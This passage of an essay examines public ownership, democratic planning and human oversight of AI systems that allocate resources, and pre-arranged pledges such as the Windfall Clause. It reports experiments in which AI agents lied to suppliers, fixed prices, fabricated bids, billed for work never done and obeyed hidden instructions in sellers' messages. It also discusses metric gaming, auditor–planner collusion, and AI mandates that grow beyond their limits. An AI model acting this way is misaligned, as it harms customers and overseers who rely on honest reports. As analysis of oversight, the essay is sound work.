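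Sanders wants public ownership to bring control as much as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that voting shares and equal representation on each board would let the government block decisions that hurt people, such as those that cause mass unemployment. But a seven-member board appointed by the president, with the Senate's consent, would cast those votes. Most forecasts of extreme concentration of power already centre on heads of government, and the bill would give one of them a good deal of influence over every leading AI company at once. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, cannot hold more than 10% of the votes in most companies. The bill also may not survive in court, as the Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer of shares as unconstitutional, in a report covered by IANS's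 *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

Even a small stake creates a conflict of interest for a government that also regulates AI. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials would then have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI model. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the government would have a reason never to let them fail. Sanders's bill bans the fund from paying for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money.

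Voters would acquire the same conflict of interest. If a safety rule delayed new models and cut the companies' value by a tenth, Sanders's $1,000 payment would fall to $900. The conflict would be weaker if the fund held shares across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, or if a rule gave its managers no say in regulation. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits.

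### The case for democratic planning

A state could own all the capital without planning its use. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns the capital and AI entrepreneurs use it to compete, set prices and try out new products. People receive cash and decide only what to consume. Supporters of democratic planning want people to also decide what gets produced.

Full automation strengthens the case for public planning in one respect. In a market, people influence production through what they spend, so most people have some influence while they earn wages. If nearly all income went to a few owners, the economy would mostly make what those owners wanted, even under perfect competition. A plan could give each citizen's wants equal weight. Supporters of planning also argue that voters could choose cleaner air or shorter supply lines directly, whereas a market accounts for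 these only if somebody puts a price on them.

The schemes differ in how people would decide. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Cockshott and Cottrell proposed that citizens vote on how much of the economy's labor should go to broad uses such as health care or investment, while councils of citizens drawn by lot oversee the planners. Shoppers would still choose their own goods, and planners would increase production of whatever sold out. Robin Hahnel's *Democratic Economic Planning* (2021) gives local councils a larger role in planning. Consumers propose what they want, workers propose what they will make, and a board raises the estimated price of anything in short supply until the proposals match. This resembles Lange's planning board, with councils in place of managers. In *New Left Review* in 2025, Aaron Benanav argued for public investment decisions that weigh several goals without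 reducing them to one number.

This process takes many meetings, and people who enjoy meetings tend to dominate them. AI could help by drafting each household's proposal and explaining what a vote would change. But people would then depend on whoever supplied the AI while they set the weights in the plan.

Trammell and Patel do not advocate planning, but they see a stronger case for it than most economists would. If large pools of capital earn higher returns, the most efficient arrangement would be to put all capital in one place and share the proceeds equally. In their view, the main reason to keep private property after full automation is to keep power spread out. The choice between private and public ownership therefore depends mostly on whether a public planner would be safe.

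### One owner for everything

In 1935 Mexico's government set up a company, PIPSA, to supply the country's newspapers with paper. PIPSA kept a near-monopoly for decades, and governments could punish a critical publication by cutting its supply, without banning it or arresting its editor. A state that allocated everything could do the same with electricity, housing or computing power.

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that economic power can offset political power if the two are separate, but that a dissident has no one else to turn to if both are in the same hands. When Hollywood studios refused to employ suspected communists in the 1950s, some blacklisted writers kept working under false names because producers wanted good scripts. Dalton Trumbo even won an Oscar as "Robert Rich". If the state had been the only employer, there would have been no rival producer to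 hire him.

Friedman's example depends on there being many producers, which private ownership alone does not guarantee. If one company's AI ran the whole economy, a critic of the company would be as badly off as a critic of a state that ran it, and could not vote the company out. Public control therefore looks safer than a private monopoly, as long as elections still work, but more dangerous than many independent owners. An advocate of public control needs to show either that ownership will not stay divided among many owners, perhaps because one large firm is so much more productive, or that a public planner can divide power among several independent bodies.

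### Dividing up a public planner

In one design, an elected body sets the planner's objective, a second body runs the AI that allocates resources, and a third audits the results. Britain has run its monetary policy in a similar way since 1997. The government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and a committee of Parliament questions the Bank about its choices.

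An auditor could check some parts of a plan without being as capable as the planner. In the earlier example with 10 units of steel, 18 of power, and tractors and refrigerators worth 3 and 5, suppose the planner reports a plan worth 38 and shadow prices of 2 for steel and 1 for power. The auditor checks that neither product is worth more than its inputs cost at those prices. A tractor's inputs cost 2 + 1 = 3 and a refrigerator's cost 2 + 3 = 5, the same as the products are worth. No plan can therefore be worth more than all the available inputs, which cost 10 × 2 + 18 × 1 = 38. The planner's plan is worth 38, so no other plan can be worth more. This test works for a linear plan of any size and takes far less computation than finding the plan.

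It does not show that 18 units of power were actually available, or that the weights were the ones the elected body chose. To check this, the auditor would need its own meters, inspectors and computers, and an AI from a different developer. It would also need the authority to stop a plan. If the three bodies disagreed, a default such as last year's plan would have to apply. Otherwise, any one of them could block the country's food supply until it got its way. Separating the bodies would achieve very little if the same president could dismiss the heads of all three.

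The state could go further by dividing its capital among rival planners and letting each citizen choose every year which of them manages her share, so that a planner that treated people badly would lose resources. The loss in efficiency might be small. If two planners each get half the steel and half the power, each makes 3 tractors and 2 refrigerators, worth 19, and together they match the single plan's 38. The loss comes from fixed costs. If every planner needs 2 units of power just to operate, a single planner can reach 36 and two planners only 34, so adding the second planner reduces output by about 6%. Many people would accept that loss to have an alternative. But the planners would have to stay independent of each other, which five copies of the same model would not be.

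People could also have a right to leave the plan and trade with each other. Planned economies have allowed some of this. Soviet farm workers sold food from small private plots, and in the 1980s China let state factories sell whatever they made above their quota at market prices, and the market eventually outgrew the plan. To use this right, people would need property to take with them and a way to support themselves outside the plan. A farmer who can buy electricity only from the planner is still in the planner's power, so anyone who left would need guaranteed access to the grid on equal terms.

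Letting members leave can also undo the sharing that the plan was meant to achieve. Suppose five farms would produce 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 alone. A plan raises each farm's output by half and shares the total equally, so each gets 45. The best farm leaves, because it can make 50 alone. The average falls to 37.5, so the second-best farm leaves too, and the other three end up with 30 each. If the plan doubled output, each farm would get 60 and none would leave. A fee for leaving would hold a less productive plan together, but a planner that set its own fee could make it too high for anyone to pay. The problem mostly disappears if citizens start with equal shares of capital in their own names, as under universal basic capital, because those who leave then take no more capital than those who stay each keep.

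## Can people supervise an AI that allocates better than they can?

An auditor with modest computing power can check that no other plan scores higher on the objective that officials gave an AI planner. That check is enough only if the objective includes everything that matters. A plan may score well because it neglects something the objective omits, and this is hard to spot if the planner understands the economy better than anyone who checks its work. The AI may then hold control, whoever formally owns it, either because its aims differ from its operators' or because the operators can't judge its plans and so approve whatever it proposes.

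### Why good results can mislead

Suppose an AI takes over the repair crews of a city's water company. Out of every 100 hours, the crews used to spend 80 fixing leaks and 20 inspecting old mains. The city measures repairs, waiting times and cost. The AI moves 15 hours from inspections to repairs, so repairs rise by 19%, waiting times fall and costs stay the same. The city sees no problem in these figures for several years, until the old mains start to burst.

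A human manager could make the same cut, but another engineer would probably see what was wrong with it. If the AI knows more about pipes than any engineer, the cut has two plausible explanations. The AI may have learned to detect weak mains from pressure readings, which would make most inspections unnecessary. Or it may have cut the inspection hours because no target protected them. The city's figures would look the same in both cases. The city could add a target for inspections, but the AI might then take the hours from something else that nobody measures.

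*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives more reasons to distrust a track record. An AI with wide powers changes the economy so much that people can no longer tell what would have happened without it. It can also predict which figures its overseers will check, and influence those figures. It may be the only one able to tell whether the figures still measure what people care about.

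A government could deal with part of this by giving the AI fifty cities to manage and leaving fifty similar ones to human managers. The comparison would soon show whether repairs were faster, and after a few decades whether the mains lasted. This method would work badly for effects that cross city boundaries. If the AI bought up all the spare parts, its cities would look better partly because the others had got worse.

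### Shops run by AI

In experiments so far, AI systems have made economic decisions on a very small scale. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, let staff talk it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

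The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The AI shopkeeper got better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But people could still fool the AI easily. It was ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, which a 1958 US law forbids. It also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire and the offer was below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters got an AI vending machine to give away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

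Experiments in 2026 gave AI more freedom. An AI manager in a San Francisco shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. That seems defensible, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a test that gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did, after email providers blocked it for sending too many messages. The company cancelled the invoices. An owner who looked only at the amount billed would have thought Qwen was the best of the seven.

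The newest models have done better, though still not well. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave each of three models five businesses to start, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. The individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give these totals:

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
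| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers. All 15 businesses lost money, so a business that did nothing would have beaten them. Over a year, an owner would probably prefer Fable, which had at least found customers, but a ranking by 77-hour profit can't show that. The losses also leave out the cost of running the models.

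Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. So the evidence comes from AI whose work people can still judge. Anyone who has run a shop can see what is wrong with a false invoice, but that doesn't show that people could spot the errors of an AI that ran shops better than they did.

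### When only the bank balance counts

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score has risen by about $820 a month.

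A model's balance does not show how it made its money. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with rivals, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids.

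Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels with Opus 4.8 than with earlier Claude models, and no sign of the deception or power-seeking those models had shown. Opus 4.8 also earned less. The models differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that honesty reduced its earnings. But an owner who chose by bank balance would have picked a less honest model.

Models may also behave differently in a simulation, perhaps because they treat it as a game. In the November test, which involved real businesses, Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice.

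### Prices and markets run by AI agents

In a 2024 study, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each copy was given past prices and its own notes, but the two could not communicate. Nobody told them to collude, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they mentioned that a lower price sells more. Both sets of instructions would look harmless to a supervisor.

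Newer models have also colluded openly. In July 2026 Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in charge of rival vending machines on the same simulated street and let them email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Japanese site TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. The broken deal suggests that a cartel of AI agents can fail as human cartels do, when a member undercuts the agreed price, which is mildly good news for customers.

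Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, tested AI agents on both sides of a simulated market, with 100 shopping for customers and 300 selling for businesses such as restaurants. The best models came close to the ideal matches when the search tool showed them the right businesses. With realistic search they did worse, and they tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Some models, including GPT-4o, also sent payments to dishonest sellers who had hidden instructions in their messages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well shop better. But customers would find a bias toward first offers hard to notice, since each would get something acceptable and never see the better offer that came later.

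### Rost's six conditions for authority

Rost considers what would happen if such an AI received official power. In this hypothetical case, a constitution gives a superintelligent AI authority over one limited field, and people can suspend it or decline to renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI is aligned enough to attempt the job it was given. The question is whether the arrangement could meet six conditions that people normally expect of powerful unelected bodies such as central banks:

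| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The AI can give citizens reasons they are able to assess | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what smaller bodies cannot | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might fix it |
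| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a perfectly kind AI that nobody could overrule would still leave people unfree.

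Whether the AI's allocation is legitimate depends on why people can't follow its reasoning. American judges have used the program COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer kept the method as a trade secret, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not compel disclosure. But people could have understood the method if they had seen it, because the program was a simple statistical model. Rost expects that no human could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, even with full access to it. Rost accepts that this failure could be temporary if people only lack the right tools to read the reasoning.

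Existing checks can make up for one another's weaknesses. If a central bank publishes vague minutes, legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else when the term ends. Suppose a parliament, a court and the press each miss one bad decision in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad decision in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same decisions because none of them can understand the AI, one in ten gets through. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together in this way, because each depends on people being able to judge the AI for themselves.

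This seems right about checks that depend on following the AI's reasoning, but people can sometimes check an answer without knowing how anyone reached it. An auditor, for example, can check a plan by using its shadow prices. A superintelligence could likewise find a plan by a method people cannot understand and then prove in simple steps that the plan meets its targets. Such a proof would help the water company with its repair schedule, but it would not show whether the company had chosen the right targets.

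### Could people leave it to trade?

People would have less need to judge an AI's plans if they could decide who owns what and leave the rest to trade. Economists' formal argument for this is the second welfare theorem. According to this theorem, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade at market prices. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

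Suppose Ann has ten loaves and eight bundles of firewood, and Ben has only two bundles. They like the two goods equally and prefer a balance, so one loaf trades for one bundle. Without government intervention, Ben trades a bundle for a loaf and ends up with one of each, while Ann has nine of each. If the government first gives Ben eight of Ann's loaves, he trades three loaves for three bundles, and both end up with five of each. The government has to choose the transfer, but it doesn't have to plan what each person consumes.

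Even the textbook theorem assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists seven conditions that the standard proof needs once some participants are superintelligent:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Some set of prices supports the intended outcome | Large fixed costs leave no price at which firms would choose it |
| There is a settled rule for whose welfare counts | Courts disagree about whether an AI has interests |
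| Rights that money cannot replace have direct protection | People receive cash in place of a right they would never sell |
| If an AI's preferences change with context, a stable rule determines which ones count | The AI wants one thing as a buyer and another as an adviser |
| Nobody manipulates others' preferences between the transfer and the trade | An AI changes what people want just before they trade |
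| Rules or prices cover AI systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves | One AI becomes a million, and each copy claims a share |
| Inspectors can detect any harmful departure from the intended outcome | The records look correct but people have received something else |

Manipulation could prevent the equal outcome the government planned for Ann and Ben, even without theft or force. If Ann's AI persuades Ben that bread is bad for him, he may voluntarily sell his eight loaves for very little.

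Perrier's conditions are necessary only for the standard proof, so a government might reach the same outcome another way if one of them fails. Some of them also matter much less if the law treats AI as a tool with no welfare of its own. The conditions on manipulation and inspection would still apply, because they protect people. Leaving allocation to trade therefore gives people less to supervise, but they would still have to recognise when an AI was manipulating them or falsifying the results.

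### AIs that audit other AIs

If people cannot judge an AI's plans, another AI might help them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate while a person decides who wins. For example, a water company's AI could defend its plan to cut pipe inspections while a rival AI looked for faults in the plan. If the rival said that the main under a certain street would burst within two years, engineers could dig it up and check that one claim. Debate works if a bad plan is easier to expose than to defend. That is plausible when the fault is a rusty pipe, but less so when it is a gradual change in who gets the best jobs.

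An auditor must also make different mistakes from the system it audits. In Project Vend's second phase, the AI shopkeeper had an AI chief executive, whose job included stopping the shopkeeper from giving too much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Auditors from different developers should do better, though they may still have learned some of the same mistakes from similar training data.

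The auditor could also collude with the planner. In the vending-machine simulation, AIs from different developers sometimes formed cartels against the people they dealt with because price-fixing was profitable. A government could therefore discourage collusion by rewarding auditors only for faults that people later confirm. But a planner that allocates computing power and electricity could offer an auditor more of both or cut it off, so the auditor would need its own supply.

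Developers already use AI monitors to review other AI systems' actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. According to the underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. AI auditors are still worth having because they can read far more than people can, but this trend makes it risky to rely on them alone.

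### Narrow jobs and reversible decisions

People can judge an AI more easily if it has a narrow job with results they can see. In Project Vend, an agent that sold T-shirts and other merchandise did better than the AI chief executive. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the agent's role was clearly distinct from the shopkeeper's. An AI that controls only water repair crews cannot take money from schools to improve its figures.

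But Rost expects an AI's narrow job to grow. Legislators who see the AI run water well may vote to give it electricity too. In a drought it may exceed its powers, and they may approve this afterwards because it worked. It may also point out, correctly, that water depends on energy and farming. Rost suggests a different safeguard for each of these cases: a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body that decides where the AI's job ends. All three would have to hold even when there are good arguments for giving the AI more to do. Even a narrow job can carry a lot of power, since whoever controls the electricity can decide which factories run.

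People could also let the AI decide only what they can later undo. Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The people around him expected him to step down and could make him regret refusing, but an AI might have no such reason to give up its authority.

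To undo a decision, people have to notice that it was wrong, have the authority to change it and still know how to do the work. The water company could keep a tenth of its crews under human dispatchers. With the AI's crews spending 95 hours on repairs and the others 80, this would reduce total repairs by about 1.6%, a small loss for preserving the dispatchers' skill. If the AI's crews became ten times as productive as the others, the loss would rise to 9%, and managers would be under pressure to stop. Laws that require human decisions could help managers resist that pressure, provided the people making the decisions get enough real practice.

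A sensible rule would let the AI decide freely on changes that are easy to reverse, such as a month's trial of a new bus timetable, and require a long public review for changes that are not, such as a dam that floods a valley. The rule is difficult to apply when many small steps add up to a change that is hard to reverse, as in gradual disempowerment. For example, a city can reopen one closed bakery, but it may have nobody to run it once the last baker has retired.

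### Would an AI restrain itself?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) argues that an AI might, for its own reasons, refuse to become too powerful. He starts from Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up taking all the world's resources. In Gans's model, anyone can seize the resources of anyone weaker. The paperclip AI starts with no power. It can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power.

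Suppose the paperclip AI buys 100 tonnes of steel a year and turns it into paperclips. If it switches on a stronger, power-seeking AI, that AI will take the steel to gain more power, and no paperclips will get made. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem as the people who built it, so it leaves the other AI off. It will still use research AIs, because they cannot seize anything.

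The paperclip AI might try to give the new AI the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the new AI could never be certain it had enough power to do its job, so it would keep using resources to get more power. This assumes that an AI is no better than people at giving another AI the right goal. A superintelligence might be much better at it, and if it made copies that shared its aims, as Dai imagines, there would be no conflict between them. Gans also accepts that the result fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goal.

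Competition weakens the argument further. People know about the control problem and still build more capable AI, partly because their rivals do. If several AIs were competing for steel, one that refused to take that risk might lose everything to a rival that took it.

Gans concludes that a powerless paperclip AI could get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence could not make people worse off. But people who never trade with the AI can still lose if it bids up the price of the steel or electricity they need. The model also assumes the AI starts with no power. If people had already put an AI in charge of electricity, freight and food, it would not need to switch on a stronger one.

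## Why design the rules before the technology arrives?

A water company can take back control of its repair crews from an AI if it still employs human dispatchers, but probably not if it dismissed the last one ten years ago. Many checks on an AI that allocates resources depend on timing in this way. A stronger argument for early rules is that the checks must be working before the technology arrives, because whoever controls it could block them afterward.

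There are four separate arguments for designing the rules early. People have more bargaining power while others need their work, contenders agree more readily before they know who will win, legislatures may be too slow for rapid change, and the first arrangements may last a very long time. The first two arguments share a problem, because somebody has to enforce the agreement after the conditions that produced it are gone.

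### Bargaining while work still matters

If AI is going to weaken strikes, lorry drivers should make their demands before driverless lorries arrive. Trammell and Ho make a related point about sharing wealth after AGI, arguing that better technology will give a society more ways to share control of its machines, but that fewer of them may remain politically possible.

The drivers' demands matter as much as their timing. A firm could break a promise of lifelong payments once a strike would cost it almost nothing, so early bargaining helps most when it gets people assets, votes or legal rights that they would keep even if their work were no longer needed.

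Employees may also use their leverage to weaken oversight of their company's leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose job was to check the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman from that role. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees used their enormous leverage to defeat the board, and they would lose that leverage if AI took over their research.

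### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Suppose five firms are racing to build the first superintelligence, which will earn the winner 1,000 and the others nothing. Each has a 20% chance of winning. If all five pledge half of any winnings to the public before the race is decided, the expected cost to each firm is 100 (20% of 500). A firm might pay that for the goodwill of its customers, staff and legislators. Once everyone knows the result, the same pledge costs the winner 500 and the losers nothing. The four losers would still sign, but they would have no winnings to share.

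A firm gives up more by signing the pledge once it takes the lead. If its chance has grown to 60%, it gives up 300. Overconfident firms also expect to give up more. If each of the five believes it has a 40% chance, each expects to give up 200, although they cannot all be right.

The firms could instead insure one another. If the winner puts half its gain into a pool that all five split equally, the winner ends up with 600 and each loser with 100. Each firm's expected income is still 200, but no firm ends up with nothing. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) recommends a scheme of this kind for power as well as money. It suggests that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the idea to the United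 States and China. Each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so each could gain by promising now to respect the other if it wins. Both papers call this acting behind a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it.

The argument assumes that contenders dislike risk. A founder or head of state who wants to shape the whole future may prefer the gamble.

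It also does little for anyone outside the race. A country with no AI industry has no chance of winning that it could offer in exchange. Bostrom and colleagues argue from fairness that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger from superintelligence, so she should get a share of the benefits. That share could be cheap to provide. They calculate that once the world economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, 5% of world output would give everyone $40,000 a year. In such a rich world, they think the important thing is to make sure that the share is not zero.

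### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned this reasoning into a draft commitment. An AI firm would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and would do so before it had a serious prospect of earning them. The rate rises with the firm's profits as a share of world output. At 2026's world output of about $128 trillion, the proposed brackets would be:

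| Profits as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Share of profits in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12.8 trillion | 50% |

In the paper's example, a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion that year, a little under a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the total expected cost of signing at about $650 million for a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of such profits. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

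There is also a legal reason to sign early. American courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers knew at the time. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. Facebook had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, so the grant would have been absurd if anyone had known how the options would turn out, but it was reasonable when Facebook made it. A promise to give away $488 billion should likewise be easier to defend if the firm makes it while it is still very unlikely to earn the money.

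O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but argue that a pledge needs only a firm's consent, while a tax needs a political majority, and that a pledge can pay people in other countries. They also worry about loopholes and creative accounting. A pledge meant to limit control has a serious gap, because a firm that spends everything it earns on more robots and data centres may report little profit and so owe almost nothing while it takes over one industry after another.

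### What became of such pledges

OpenAI had made a similar commitment in 2019, when a nonprofit controlled the whole company. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest to go to the nonprofit. In October 2025, after 18 months of negotiation involving two state attorneys general, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and 26% of the company.

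The change makes the most difference if OpenAI becomes fantastically profitable. Suppose the caps had allowed investors and staff to take $1 trillion altogether:

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation can get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would narrow the gap. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost most of its claim on the profits and much of its control. Altman said that caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. If so, the caps would seldom have cost investors anything. Investors evidently put a high value on the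 small chance of an enormous win, which they would have to give up under a windfall pledge.

The foundation itself has since committed $25 billion to curing diseases and helping society cope with AI (Nolan, 2025). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). At that rate, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years.

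Under another OpenAI promise, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the definition of AGI changed. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive. They also agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of technical progress, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

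In October 2026, Anthropic announced its own pledge to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. The wording leaves open whether each 50% is measured from the previous step or from the original baseline. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold, the board could add 10% under the first reading and 36% under the second. Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting earlier promises by the founders and staff. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, quote the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who sees "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now. The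 fund will be a limited liability company, so it does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year as an American foundation does.

### Who can hold the winner to it?

A pledge binds the winner only while someone else can enforce it. OpenAI and Microsoft could drop their AGI clause because nobody else was a party to it. But state attorneys general, who oversee charities, protected the OpenAI nonprofit's stake, which shrank in the negotiations but remained very large.

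Anthropic will own its fund. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Unless the fund's rules let outsiders sue, the public would have to rely on the people who made the promise to honor it.

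Handing over the assets early avoids part of this problem. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's proposal that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US public funds. In the five-firm race, the public would then already own 50 of the winner's 1,000, whichever firm won, and would not have to collect it afterward. Elon Musk has promised one SpaceX share to every child in America next year, according to *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026). Once a child owns the share, Musk can't undo the gift by changing his mind.

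Even ownership depends on the winner obeying the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their clause probably cannot deal with a firm that deliberately breaks its word, and a firm whose profits equal a tenth of world output might well be able to do so. AI could offer a way round this, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to let people and countries make commitments they cannot take back. If all five firms built the payment into their systems and could inspect one another's, the winner might be unable to cancel it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such agreements could continue even after every party regretted them.

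### What can wait for better AI?

If aligned AI will be so capable, perhaps people should let it design the institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the argument that only alignment deserves work now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other plan irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can.

They agree with the suggestion for some problems. Someone who spends this decade searching for drugs by hand may add little if AI is about to do it far faster. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late. But they would start now on problems that arrive before AI can help, and on those where a good opportunity closes early. They put concentration of power in both groups.

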